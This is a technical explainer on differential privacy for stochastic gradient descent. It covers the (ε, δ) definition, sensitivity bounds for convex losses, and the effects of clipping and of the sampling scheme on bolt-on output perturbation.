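# Differential privacy from the sensitivity of stochastic gradient descent to one training record

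## What differential privacy asks of a training run

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can depend on any one record in its input. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed it in 2006 for statistics about databases, and researchers have since applied it to machine learning, where the output is a trained model. The model consists of numbers called parameters, which a hospital or company may publish. Many such models are trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from initial parameters and improves them through many small updates, each using one or a few training records. If replacing one record can change the final parameters by at most some distance, then adding random noise on the scale of that distance can hide the replacement.

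Without differential privacy, an attacker who has a trained model can often tell, better than by guessing, whether a particular record was in the training set. This attack is called membership inference. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (2026) points out that when the data came from a mental health study or an addiction treatment programme, membership is itself private information.

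### Neighbouring datasets and the definition

Take two datasets of m records each that agree everywhere except in one place, where the second has a different record from the first. These are neighbouring datasets. Write S and S′ for such a pair and A for a training algorithm that makes random choices. Then A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every neighbouring pair and every set E of possible models,

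Pr[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

The probabilities come only from the random choices inside A, so the guarantee holds without any assumption about how the data were generated. The bound also holds with S and S′ swapped.

The slack δ allows for rare failures. An algorithm could satisfy the inequality and still expose each record outright with probability δ, or δm of the m records on average. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, therefore repeats the usual advice to keep δ far below 1/m.

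The number ε is harder to get a feel for. Suppose an attacker knows every record but one, and has narrowed the last one down to two equally likely candidates. With δ = 0, seeing the model can multiply the odds on the right candidate by at most e^ε, so the attacker's confidence in it can reach at most 1/(1 + e^(−ε)). *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) derives this bound along with a version for any starting belief. A related limit, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, states for any test that tries to tell S from S′, ties the share of members an attacker can catch to the share of false alarms the attacker will put up with. Working these out for a few values gives:

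| ε | Largest change in odds (e^ε) | Highest confidence, starting from 50% | Highest confidence, starting from 1% | Most members caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62% | 1.6% | 8% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 2.7% | 14% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 60% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% | 99.996% |

*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) gives the largest possible increase in an attacker's belief that a record was in the training data as (e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1). At ε = 0.5 this is 12 percentage points, so the attacker learns little whatever their initial belief. At ε = 5 it is 85 points, so the guarantee permits an attacker who began at about 8% to reach near-certainty, at about 92%.

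These bounds are ceilings, and *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) notes that real attacks typically match them or fall short. This is roughly the argument for the larger values of ε used in practice. *How to DP-fy ML* puts the usual choice below 1 for simple database statistics and up to about 10 for deep learning. Still, a privacy claim at ε = 5 relies on attackers being weaker than the definition assumes, which is mostly unnecessary at ε = 0.5. There is no standard way to choose ε. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, propose deriving it from the largest increase in an attacker's odds that the data holder will tolerate. In the two-candidate case above, allowing the odds to at most double gives ε = ln 2, or about 0.69.

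The meaning of ε also depends on which datasets count as neighbours. Much of the literature uses an add-or-remove relation instead of replacement, so that one dataset has a record the other lacks. For example, adding or removing a record changes a sum of numbers between −1 and 1 by at most 1, but replacing a −1 with a +1 changes it by 2. Replacement amounts to one removal followed by one addition, so applying the inequality twice turns an (ε, δ) guarantee under add-or-remove into a (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) guarantee under replacement. According to *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022), a guarantee under replacement also holds under add-or-remove with the same parameters, provided the algorithm accepts a blank record in place of a real one.

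*Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) points out that most software libraries compute ε under add-or-remove, which protects whether someone is in the dataset. Someone whose participation is already known, but who wants to keep a diagnosis private, needs the replacement version. When Pradhan and colleagues attacked privately trained models by trying to tell which of two versions of a record had been used in training, the leakage exceeded the add-or-remove ε but stayed within the replacement ε. A vendor may promise that nobody can re-identify a person in its database, and the buyer has to judge how much protection that promise gives. Checks like this are part of why NIST, the US standards agency, finalised its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* in 2025.

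Replacement also has a technical advantage for SGD. Both datasets have m records, so the two training runs make the same number of updates, and their updates can be matched one to one.

### Two runs, one record apart

Let ℓ(w; z) be the loss, a number that measures how badly a model with parameters w does on record z. Its gradient ∇ℓ(w; z) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. SGD takes a small step the other way:

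wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇ℓ(wₜ; zₜ),

where zₜ is the record in use at update t and η is the step size. With batches of b records, the average of b gradients takes the place of the single one. One run through all m records is a pass, and k passes with single records make T = km updates.

There are two common ways to choose zₜ. One is to shuffle the records into a random permutation and go through them in that order, pass after pass, so that each record comes up exactly k times. The other is to draw a record at random, independently, at every update. A given record then comes up k times on average, but it may come up more often or never. (In a single pass over a large dataset, independent draws miss about 37% of the records.)

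We can compare two training runs, one on S and one on S′, with the same starting parameters and the same order of records. After each update, we measure the straight-line distance ‖wₜ − w′ₜ‖ between the two models. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2016) analyses SGD this way, using a recursion that bounds each distance in terms of the previous one.

A model with a single parameter w shows how replacing one training record affects a run. Let the loss on a record z be ½(w − z)², so that training estimates an average, and let w start at 0 with learning rate η = 0.1. On the records 1, 0, 1, 0, w takes the values 0.1, 0.09, 0.181 and 0.1629. If the second record is replaced by a 1, w takes the values 0.1, 0.19, 0.271 and 0.2439. The distance between the runs is therefore 0, then 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081. The runs are identical until they reach the replaced record. At that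 update they follow different gradients and separate by at most the combined length of their two steps. They then process identical records from different positions, so their gradients still differ slightly. In this example that difference brings the runs closer together, but with other losses the distance can stay the same or grow.

The sensitivity Δ is the largest distance that can result at the end. If r stands for the algorithm's random choices (for shuffled SGD, the order of the records), then

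Δ = max ‖A(r; S) − A(r; S′)‖,

where the maximum runs over all neighbouring pairs and all values of r. In the example, if records lie between 0 and 1 and training makes one pass, Δ is 0.1. The worst case is a replaced record that comes last, when no later updates remain to shrink the distance.

### Why a short distance still needs noise

A small Δ does not by itself make a training run private. Suppose an attacker knows the other three records, the order, the starting point and the step size, and sees the published value 0.1629. The attacker can run the training once with each candidate for the missing record. One run reproduces 0.1629 to the last digit and the other gives 0.2439, which identifies the record. A difference of a billionth would identify it just as well. The set E that contains only 0.1629 has probability 1 under one dataset and 0 under the other, so no finite ε satisfies the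 definition.

Shuffling does not help here, because two 1s and two 0s end at 0.19 or below in any order, while three 1s and a 0 end at 0.2439 or above. The output therefore reveals which dataset was used, even to someone who does not know the order. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2009) similarly points out that training that finds the exact minimum of the loss is not differentially private for any ε. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) states the general rule that no perfectly accurate and deterministic technique can be private.

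Adding noise on the right scale to the final parameters fixes this. The noise is one draw from a distribution whose density changes by a factor of at most e^ε over any distance up to Δ. If two models are at most Δ apart, the densities of their noisy versions differ by a factor of at most e^ε at every point, which is the definition of differential privacy with δ = 0. Gaussian noise requires a small positive δ because its tails fall off too steeply for one fixed factor to hold everywhere. The attacker who sees 0.17 can now no longer say with any confidence whether the value before noise was 0.1629 or 0.2439. Further computation does not help, because any processing of a differentially private output that does not go back to the data keeps the same ε and δ.

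This argument compares two runs that use the records in the same order, but two real runs may shuffle differently. *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2017) closes this gap with a short lemma. If the random choices do not depend on the data, every order r is exactly as likely under S as under S′. Because the noise guarantees the inequality for each r separately, the inequality still holds after averaging over r, and the order of the records need not stay secret. The lemma covers both shuffling and independent draws, but not a training procedure that uses the records' contents to choose the next one, for instance by favouring those with the highest loss.

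### Sensitivity is stricter than stability

Hardt and colleagues were not after privacy. They wanted to explain why models trained by SGD do about as well on new data as on their training data, and the property they proved is uniform stability. An algorithm has it, at level s, if for every neighbouring pair and every test point z,

E[ℓ(A(S); z) − ℓ(A(S′); z)] ≤ s,

where E is the average over the algorithm's random choices. This resembles sensitivity closely enough that people can mistake one for the other, but it measures the change in loss instead of the change in parameters, and it takes an average over the randomness where sensitivity takes the worst case.

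If the gradient of the loss on any record never exceeds L in length, the loss changes by at most L times the distance the parameters move, so a bound on that distance also bounds the change in loss. A bound on the change in loss does not bound the distance, because two models can lie far apart and make nearly identical predictions. Zhao notes that stability can hold in that situation while privacy fails. For example, swapping two hidden units of a neural network, together with all their connections, leaves every prediction unchanged, but someone reading the parameters sees a different list.

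The averaging over r matters just as much. Under independent draws the replaced record comes up k times on average, the same as under shuffling, and Hardt and colleagues' proofs work almost identically for both. But one possible sequence of draws picks the replaced record at every update, and a maximum over r has to include it. With 60,000 records and ten passes, the replaced record can come up as many as 600,000 times under independent draws, compared with 10 under shuffling. One could try to account for the unlikely sequences in δ, but that takes an extra argument. Without it, noise scaled to the average distance may be too small to protect runs that draw the replaced record unusually often. This is why the order of the records, which hardly matters for stability, matters a great deal for a guarantee based on sensitivity. Wu and colleagues describe differential privacy as a kind of "worst-case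 stability".

### Where the method came from

In 2006, Dwork and colleagues proposed adding noise in proportion to sensitivity, a method now called output perturbation. Chaudhuri and colleagues, building on 2008 work by Chaudhuri and Monteleoni, applied it to classifiers such as logistic regression. They proved that replacing one of m records moves the exact minimiser of the training objective by at most 2/(mΛ), provided that records are scaled to length at most 1 and the objective includes a penalty of weight Λ on large parameters. With 10,000 records and Λ = 0.01, the bound is 0.02.

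A theorem about the exact minimum does not cover SGD, which stops somewhere near it. In 2016, Hardt and colleagues addressed this gap by analyzing the SGD updates directly. A year later, Wu, Chaudhuri and colleagues turned that average-case analysis into a worst-case bound on how far changing one record can move the trained model, which let them add noise just once, after ordinary training. They called the approach "bolt-on" because it leaves the training code unchanged. In Bismarck, a system for running SGD inside a database, it took about ten lines of Python, while two earlier methods that add noise at every update required changes to the underlying C code.

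For a particular model, the work goes in this order:

1. Decide what counts as one record, take replacement as the neighbouring relation, and keep everything except the final parameters secret.
2. Check that the loss has gradients of bounded length, that those gradients change smoothly, and that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys). Find the constants that go with these properties.
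3. Combine the constants with the step size, the number of passes and the batch size to bound Δ.
4. Choose ε and δ, draw noise on the scale of Δ, and add it once to the final parameters.
5. Measure the accuracy that the noise costs, and compare it with that of other private training methods at the same ε and δ.

Neural networks fail the convexity check in step 2, and for them the noise generally has to go in during training.

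## Checking the Lipschitz, smoothness and convexity assumptions

The Lipschitz constant L limits how far the update on the replaced record can separate the two training runs. The smoothness β and the convexity of the loss determine whether updates on the records both runs share then shrink, preserve or increase that distance.

The Lipschitz, smoothness and convexity assumptions have to hold for every record that could appear in a dataset, because differential privacy covers replacing a record with any other possible record. Measuring the constants only on the records in one dataset is therefore not enough.

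### How each assumption limits the distance

An L-Lipschitz loss has gradients of norm at most L, so an update with step size η moves the model by at most ηL. When the two runs use different records, the distance between their models therefore grows by at most 2ηL.

For the records that both runs share, a loss with one parameter shows most of what can happen. Let ℓ(w) = (a/2)(w − z)², where a is the curvature. The gradient is a(w − z), so an update turns w into (1 − ηa)w + ηaz. If two models both take this update, the term ηaz cancels in their difference, and they end up |1 − ηa| times as far apart as before. This multiplier is the expansion factor. Its largest value depends on the curvatures that the assumptions allow:

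- If the loss is β-smooth and nothing more, a can lie anywhere between −β and β. The worst case is a = −β, where the loss is a hilltop and the updates drive the models down opposite sides. The factor is then 1 + ηβ.
- If the loss is also convex, a lies between 0 and β, and the factor is at most 1 as long as η ≤ 2/β. Larger steps overshoot the minimum so badly that the distance grows. For example, η = 3/β and a = β give a factor of 2.
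- If the loss is γ-strongly convex, a lies between γ and β. With η ≤ 1/β, the flattest case a = γ gives the largest factor, which is 1 − ηγ.

The earlier example had a = 1 and η = 0.1, which gives a factor of 0.9.

The same three factors hold with any number of parameters. Let ℓ be β-smooth and let G(w) = w − η∇ℓ(w) be the update. Then ‖G(w) − G(w′)‖ ≤ ρ‖w − w′‖ for all w and w′, where

- ρ = 1 + ηβ for any such loss,
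- ρ = 1 if ℓ is convex and η ≤ 2/β,
- ρ = 1 − ηγ if ℓ is γ-strongly convex and η ≤ 1/β.

Hardt and colleagues collected this expansion lemma from older work on optimisation. The factor 1 + ηβ follows from the triangle inequality, since the two gradients differ by at most β‖w − w′‖. For the convex case, expand the square:

‖G(w) − G(w′)‖² = ‖w − w′‖² − 2η⟨∇ℓ(w) − ∇ℓ(w′), w − w′⟩ + η²‖∇ℓ(w) − ∇ℓ(w′)‖².

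Gradients of smooth convex losses are co-coercive, which means that the inner product in the middle term is at least ‖∇ℓ(w) − ∇ℓ(w′)‖²/β. The last two terms therefore sum to at most −η(2/β − η)‖∇ℓ(w) − ∇ℓ(w′)‖², which is zero or negative when η ≤ 2/β.

For the strongly convex case, write ℓ(w) = (γ/2)‖w‖² + φ(w). The remainder φ is convex and (β − γ)-smooth, and the update becomes

G(w) = (1 − ηγ)[w − η′∇φ(w)], with η′ = η/(1 − ηγ).

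The bracket is an ordinary gradient update on φ with step size η′. If η ≤ 1/β, then η′ ≤ 2/(β − γ), so the bracket multiplies the distance between two points by at most 1, and the full update multiplies it by at most 1 − ηγ.

Published proofs use several versions of the contraction factor for strongly convex losses. The lemma of Hardt and colleagues has 1 − ηβγ/(β + γ), which is correct but weaker than 1 − ηγ, and equals 1 − ηγ/2 when γ = β. Wu and colleagues also quote 1 − 2ηβγ/(β + γ), which is too strong because a quadratic with curvature γ in one direction and a larger curvature β in another has the larger factor 1 − ηγ. Their sensitivity bounds use only 1 − ηγ, so the error doesn't affect them.

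The lemma still holds with two common additions to SGD, batching and projection. Averaging gradients over a batch preserves L, β and γ, because the average of several losses with these constants has the same constants. Projection moves the weights to the nearest point of a ball after an update, which never increases the distance between two models.

### Constants for common models

Logistic regression predicts a label y, either +1 or −1, from a list of features x. Its loss is ln(1 + exp(−y⟨w, x⟩)), where ⟨w, x⟩ is the sum of the features weighted by w. The gradient is −ysx, where s is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. If every x has length at most 1, the gradient does too, so L = 1. The curvature along x is s(1 − s)‖x‖², which is at most 1/4, so the loss is 1/4-smooth. The curvature is zero in every direction perpendicular to x, so γ = 0.

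Wu and colleagues use β = 1. This is safe because a β-smooth loss is also smooth for any larger constant, but this choice limits η to 2 when the lemma would allow up to 8.

A quadratic penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² adds λ to the curvature in every direction, which gives γ = λ and β = 1 + λ (or 1/4 + λ with the tighter value). It also adds λw to the gradient. This term is bounded only if the weights stay within some radius R, which gives L = 1 + λR. Hardt and colleagues show how to choose R without looking at the data. At w = 0 the logistic loss is ln 2 on every record, so the minimiser must satisfy (λ/2)‖w‖² ≤ ln 2. For λ = 0.01 this gives R ≈ 11.8 and L ≈ 1.12. The training code rescales w to length R after any update that leaves it longer.

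The support vector machine (SVM) uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩), which has a corner at y⟨w, x⟩ = 1. The Huber SVM replaces the corner with a parabolic piece that extends h to either side. The slope then rises from −1 to 0 over a width of 2h, so the curvature there is 1/(2h). Softmax regression extends logistic regression to more than two classes, with one weight vector per class.

Kirschte, Meiser and colleagues (2022) derived constants for both models in *Private Blind Model Averaging*. Before the penalty is added, L is only √2 times as large for softmax regression as for logistic regression, regardless of the number of classes. Their values of β grow with the number of parameters, and bounding the largest curvature directly gives smaller ones. With 784 features, ten classes and λ = 0.1, their formula for softmax regression gives a β of about 8.9, while the direct bound gives 0.6,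 which allows steps about 15 times as large.

The table uses the direct bounds, for records of length at most 1 and weights within radius R:

| Model | L | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, penalty λ | 1 + λR | 1/4 + λ | λ |
| Huber SVM, penalty λ | 1 + λR | 1/(2h) + λ | λ |
| Softmax regression, penalty λ | √2 + λR | 1/2 + λ | λ |

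If records can have length up to c, the first term of L grows by a factor of c and the first term of β by a factor of c².

### Mistakes that invalidate the constants

If one feature is annual income, with values up to 50,000, and nobody rescales it, then logistic regression has an L of at least 50,000 and a β of at least 625 million. The lemma then gives a factor of 1 only for steps below about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A program that still assumes L = 1 gives no error message but adds noise 50,000 times too small. The intercept, which many programs implement as an extra feature equal to 1, can cause a milder version of this mistake. If the program appends the intercept after scaling records to length 1, their length can reach √2, and noise based on L = 1 is about 30% too small. Kirschte and colleagues avoid this by including the intercept before they limit the length.

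Scaling can also break the guarantee if the scale factor depends on the private data. Dividing every record by the largest length in the dataset brings all lengths to at most 1, but replacing the largest record can then change every other scaled record too. For example, take the loss ½(w − z)² with η = 0.1 and a dataset of 100 records that all equal 1. One pass from w = 0 ends very near 1. Replacing the first record with 100 makes the other 99 records equal 0.01 after division by the maximum, so the run ends very near 0.01. The two results differ by about 0.99, almost ten times the sensitivity of 0.1 that holds for records between 0 and 1. Standardising features by their mean and standard deviation has the same flaw.

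The fix is to choose a length c before seeing the data and shorten any record longer than c to length c. The change to each record then does not depend on the other records.

Many training programs apply a quadratic penalty without confining the weights. L is then infinite, so a theorem that requires a finite L does not apply. This requirement is partly an artefact of the proof. The penalty's gradient does not depend on the record, so it cancels when the proof compares the updates for two records at the same weights, and a more careful argument could avoid the limit R on the weights. However, Wu and colleagues' bound uses the full L = 1 + λR, so anyone relying on it needs to confine the weights by projection.

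### Losses with corners

The hinge loss is convex and Lipschitz, but its slope jumps at the corner, so it is not β-smooth for any finite β. Suppose x = 1, y = 1 and the step size is η = 0.1. A model at w = 0.999 has slope −1 and moves to 1.099, while a model at w = 1.001 has slope 0 and stays there. The distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.098, a factor of 49, and this factor increases without bound as the two models start closer together on opposite sides of the corner.

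Convexity still helps. It keeps the inner product in the expanded square from being negative, so an update on a shared record adds at most η²(2L)² to the squared distance. Over T updates this comes to a distance of at most 2ηL√T. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, turned this idea into full bounds. With L = 1 and weights confined to a ball of radius 1, SGD that goes through the records in a fixed order satisfies

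Δ ≤ 2η√T + 4ηT/m.

This holds with certainty, so it can serve as a sensitivity bound. For independent draws, the proven bound of 4(η√T + ηT/m) is guaranteed only with high probability.

The √T term can make the bound useless. One pass over 60,000 records with η = 0.01 gives a bound of about 4.9, but two points in the ball are never more than 2 apart. The corresponding bound for a smooth convex loss is 0.02. To match that with the hinge loss, η would have to be about 250 times smaller, and a single pass would then hardly train the model. A better proof could improve the constants but not remove the term, because Bassily and colleagues constructed losses, built from the maximum of several linear functions, on which two SGD runs do drift apart at this rate when the model has enough parameters.

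Smoothing the loss usually makes more sense. For the Huber SVM, h = 0.1 changes the hinge loss by at most h/4 = 0.025 and gives β = 5 before adding the penalty, so steps up to 0.4 are safe. The Moreau envelope is more general and replaces ℓ(w) with the minimum over v of ℓ(v) + (β/2)‖v − w‖². The result is convex and β-smooth, has the same L, and differs from ℓ by at most L²/(2β). With L = 1, an error of 0.01 requires β = 50 and therefore steps of at most 0.04.

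However, each gradient of the envelope requires solving a small optimisation problem. Kulkarni, Lee and Liu (2021), in *Private Non-smooth Empirical Risk Minimization and Stochastic Convex Optimization in Subquadratic Steps*, report that a 2019 algorithm by Bassily, Feldman, Talwar and Thakurta needed on the order of m^4.5 gradient computations for this reason. Kulkarni and colleagues instead smooth the loss by averaging it over a small ball around w, which reduces the order to m^1.5/d^(1/8) + m²/d. For 60,000 records and 784 parameters, ignoring constants and the privacy parameters, that is about 10⁷ gradients instead of 3 × 10²¹. Both algorithms add noise during training, so neither applies directly to the bolt-on method.

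Neural networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, have corners too. They are also non-convex, so even the √T bound does not apply.

### What clipping does to the expansion factor

Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a chosen length C to C, which guarantees L = C for any model, as Hardt and colleagues point out. In general, though, the convex bound cannot be used with clipped gradients, because the clipped update can have an expansion factor above 1 even when the loss is smooth and convex.

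A quadratic with unequal curvatures is enough to show this. Let ℓ(w) = ½w₁² + 5w₂², whose gradient is (w₁, 10w₂), with η = 0.1 and C = 1. Let the two models be at (6, 0.8) and (4, 0.3), which are 2.06 apart.

| | Model at (6, 0.8) | Model at (4, 0.3) | Distance after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | (6, 8) | (4, 3) | 1.80 |
| Clipped gradient | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.08 |

The full gradient pulls the first model back harder along w₁ than the second, because the first lies further out. But the first model's gradient is also longer overall, so clipping shortens it more and leaves the first model with the weaker pull along w₁. The clipped gradient is no longer monotone, because the inner product between the difference in positions and the difference in clipped gradients is −0.3, and for a convex loss it could not be negative. Expanding the squared distance between the models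 after a step shows that this negative inner product makes the distance grow for every step size, so smaller steps do not restore the factor of 1.

More generally, where clipping is active and the loss is twice differentiable, the clipped gradient fails to be monotone near every point where the gradient is not an eigenvector of the Hessian. In the example, these are all the points off the two axes where clipping is active.

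Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Dangerous Liaisons of Convex Learning and Non-Affine Aggregation*, prove that the problem extends beyond clipping. With two or more parameters, an update has an expansion factor of at most 1 for all smooth convex losses only if it combines the gradients as a weighted sum with non-negative weights, plus a constant. For any other rule, changing some gradient from v to u shifts the combined update in a direction other than u − v. One can then choose two models, and a convex quadratic loss whose gradient is v at one and u at the other, so that the update moves the models further apart. The theorem also covers Adam, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate, so replacing SGD with Adam also invalidates the convex bound.

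The factor 1 + ηβ still holds with clipping, because clipping projects each gradient onto a ball of radius C, which never moves two gradients further apart. *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (Chien and Li, 2024) states 1 + ηβ for clipped updates on any smooth loss, and claims the factors 1 and 1 − ηγ only when the loss already has gradients no longer than C, so that clipping changes nothing. In the quadratic example, 1 + ηβ is 2, while the actual growth was less than 1%, but a proof must use the worst-case factor at every update, and those factors multiply. Analyses of noisy training have the same problem. According to *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022), neither its own bounds nor any others that level off as training continues apply to clipped gradients in general.

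Clipping does not break these assumptions for convex generalised linear models, whose loss depends on the weights only through ⟨w, x⟩. Examples are unpenalised logistic regression, least squares and the Huber SVM. The gradient on a record is a multiple of x, so clipping only caps the slope of a convex function of one variable. The capped slope still never decreases, so it is the slope of another convex function, which is the original with its steep ends replaced by straight lines. Song, Steinke and colleagues proved this for every clipping length in *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* (2020). The new loss has L = C. It is convex and at least as smooth as the old one, so the expansion factor stays at 1. Its second derivative can jump where the straight lines begin, as *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation*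 (2024) notes, but the expansion lemma does not need a second derivative.

Even here, clipping too hard reduces accuracy. Song and colleagues constructed a logistic regression problem with L = 1 in which a clipping threshold below 1/4 leaves the training loss above its minimum by an amount that does not shrink as the dataset grows.

The exception for generalised linear models no longer holds once the clipped gradient includes a penalty, because λw generally points in a different direction from x. Song and colleagues show that for penalised SVMs, and for softmax regression with three or more classes, the clipped gradients are not the gradients of any single reasonable function. For a generalised linear model with a quadratic penalty, clipping the gradient of the data loss before adding λw solves the problem and gives a factor of 1 − ηλ for small enough steps. For softmax regression, it is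 better to shorten the records than the gradients, because limiting each record to length c caps the data gradient at √2c and leaves the loss convex and smooth.

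## Bounding the effect of one record when the loss is convex

For a convex, β-smooth loss and step sizes of at most 2/β, an update on a shared record has an expansion factor of at most 1. The distance between two training runs can therefore grow only at updates that use the replaced record. The number of these updates and the most that each can add to the distance are enough to bound the sensitivity.

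### The growth recursion

Let Dₜ = ‖wₜ − w′ₜ‖ be the distance between the two models after t updates. Both runs start from the same parameters, so D₀ = 0.

If the next update uses a shared record, both runs apply the same map G, and the expansion factor ρ gives

Dₜ₊₁ = ‖G(wₜ) − G(w′ₜ)‖ ≤ ρDₜ ≤ Dₜ.

If it uses the replaced record, the first run sees z and the second sees z′. Substituting the two updates gives

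Dₜ₊₁ = ‖(wₜ − w′ₜ) − η∇ℓ(wₜ; z) + η∇ℓ(w′ₜ; z′)‖.

By the triangle inequality, this is at most

‖wₜ − w′ₜ‖ + η‖∇ℓ(wₜ; z)‖ + η‖∇ℓ(w′ₜ; z′)‖,

and since no gradient is longer than L,

Dₜ₊₁ ≤ Dₜ + 2ηL.

The second case uses only the Lipschitz constant, so it holds for non-convex losses too.

Hardt and colleagues call this pair of inequalities the growth recursion. Their version of the second case has min(ρ, 1)Dₜ in place of Dₜ, which tightens the bound when updates bring the models closer together. The factor ρ comes from adding and subtracting G(w′ₜ), where G is now the first run's update and G′ the second's. The distance is then at most ‖G(wₜ) − G(w′ₜ)‖ + ‖G(w′ₜ) − G′(w′ₜ)‖. The first term is at most ρDₜ and the second at most 2ηL.

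When training shuffles the records and makes k passes, the replaced record comes up exactly k times. Each visit adds at most 2ηL and no other update adds anything, so

Δ ≤ 2kLη.

Wu and colleagues use this bound for convex losses. The number of parameters d does not appear in it, and m affects it only if the step size depends on m.

For example, let m = 60,000 records, L = 1, k = 10 passes and η = 1/√m ≈ 0.0041. Then Δ ≤ 20/√60,000 ≈ 0.082. Over the run's 600,000 updates, the parameters could move up to kmηL ≈ 2,449 from their starting point. The bound on Δ is always 2/m of that maximum, or 1/30,000 in this example.

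The constant in this bound can't be improved without further assumptions about the loss. Let ℓ(w; z) = −⟨w, z⟩ for records of length at most 1, so that every update adds ηz to the parameters. If the differing record is a unit vector u in one dataset and −u in the other, each visit to it moves the two runs another 2η apart in the same direction. The shared records leave the distance unchanged, so after k passes it is exactly 2kη. *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (2018) also uses a linear loss to show that the corresponding bound for gradient descent on the full dataset is tight.

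For other losses the bound can be loose. In the earlier one-parameter example, with records between 0 and 1 and η = 0.1, the bound gives 0.2 for one pass, while the true sensitivity is 0.1. The proof allows two gradients of length 1 to point in opposite directions, but in that example the two gradients differ by at most 1 at any w.

Hardt and colleagues show that for convex losses the expected distance is at most 2LηT/m. Since T = km, this average-case bound equals 2kLη, the same as the worst-case bound. Under independent draws, however, only the average-case bound holds.

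### Comparing the runs one order at a time

The recursion assumes that both runs use the records in the same order. A different order can move the model much further than one different record can. In the one-parameter example, one pass over the same 100 ones and 100 zeros ends very near 1 if the ones come last and very near 0 if the zeros come last. The distance between these results is about ten times the sensitivity of 0.1.

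Wu and colleagues' lemma removes the need to compare different orders. Let R be the algorithm's random choices, drawn without looking at the data, and suppose ‖A(r; S) − A(r; S′)‖ ≤ Δ for every neighbouring pair S, S′ and every value r of R. Let κ be noise, drawn independently of R, such that adding it to any two fixed points at most Δ apart gives outputs that satisfy the (ε, δ) inequality. Then, by the lemma, releasing A(R; S) + κ is (ε, δ)-differentially private.

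For the proof, split the probability of any set E of models according to the order:

Pr[A(R; S) + κ ∈ E] = Σᵣ Pr[R = r] · Pr[A(r; S) + κ ∈ E].

For each r, the models A(r; S) and A(r; S′) are fixed points at most Δ apart, so the sum is at most

Σᵣ Pr[R = r] · (e^ε · Pr[A(r; S′) + κ ∈ E] + δ).

The weights Pr[R = r] add up to 1, and they are the same for S′ as for S because the choices ignore the data. The last expression therefore equals

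e^ε · Pr[A(R; S′) + κ ∈ E] + δ.

The same proof works if the program publishes the order along with the model. E becomes a set of pairs (r, w), and each term of the sum uses the models that the set pairs with that r. The noise provides all of the protection, so a fixed order, such as the order of the records in the file, would give the same guarantee as shuffling, although it may train a worse model.

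The noise does have to stay secret. If a program draws both the shuffle and the noise from one random seed, publishing the seed to make the training order reproducible lets anyone recompute the noise and subtract it.

The lemma also requires the number of updates not to depend on the data. A program that stops when the training loss levels off may stop at different times on S and S′, and the recursion does not bound the distance between a model after eight passes and another after nine. Choosing the saved model with the lowest training loss causes the same problem. Wu and colleagues note that the random choices in stochastic variance reduced gradient and stochastic average gradient also do not depend on the data. The lemma therefore covers both methods, but each needs its own bound on the distance because their updates reuse older gradients.

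### Shuffling and independent draws

When records are drawn independently at each update, the replaced record could be picked every time, so the worst-case bound is 2TLη instead of 2kLη. In the example, that is about 4,900 instead of 0.082, and noise on that scale would make the model useless.

A sequence that picks it every time has probability m^(−T), though, and δ can absorb sequences this unlikely. Let X be the number of times the replaced record comes up, and choose a limit v so that Pr[X > v] ≤ δ₁. In every run with X ≤ v, the recursion gives a distance of at most 2vLη. Scale the noise to that distance so that it satisfies the inequality with parameters ε and δ₂. Splitting the sum over r into sequences within the limit and sequences beyond it gives

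Pr[A(R; S) + κ ∈ E] ≤ Σ_{r: X ≤ v} Pr[R = r] · (e^ε · Pr[A(r; S′) + κ ∈ E] + δ₂) + δ₁.

The right-hand side is at most e^ε · Pr[A(R; S′) + κ ∈ E] + δ₁ + δ₂, so the algorithm is (ε, δ₁ + δ₂)-differentially private. This argument cannot give the δ = 0 guarantee that shuffling allows.

In *Differentially Private SGD with Non-Smooth Losses*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2021) prove a guarantee for independent draws in this way, allotting half of δ to the draws and half to the noise. They bound X with a Chernoff bound, a standard estimate for sums of independent events. If the average number of visits is k, then for any a ≥ 1 the bound is Pr[X > (1 + a)k] ≤ e^(−ak/3).

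How much extra noise this requires depends on how carefully one counts. Take the same example with δ = 10⁻⁶, and allow δ₁ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the draws:

| How the proof limits the visits | Limit v | Bound on Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling, no limit needed | 10 | 0.082 |
| Exact probabilities for X | 29 | 0.24 |
| Chernoff bound for one record | 53 | 0.43 |
| Chernoff bound for all m records at once | 86 | 0.70 |

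Wang and colleagues use the last of these limits, which holds for every record simultaneously. Differential privacy needs a limit for only one record, because it compares one neighbouring pair of datasets at a time, and the two differ at a single known position. The full formula from Wang and colleagues gives about 1.17 in this example, because it also has to cover losses that are not smooth, and because working with squared distances increases the bound by a further factor of about 1.7.

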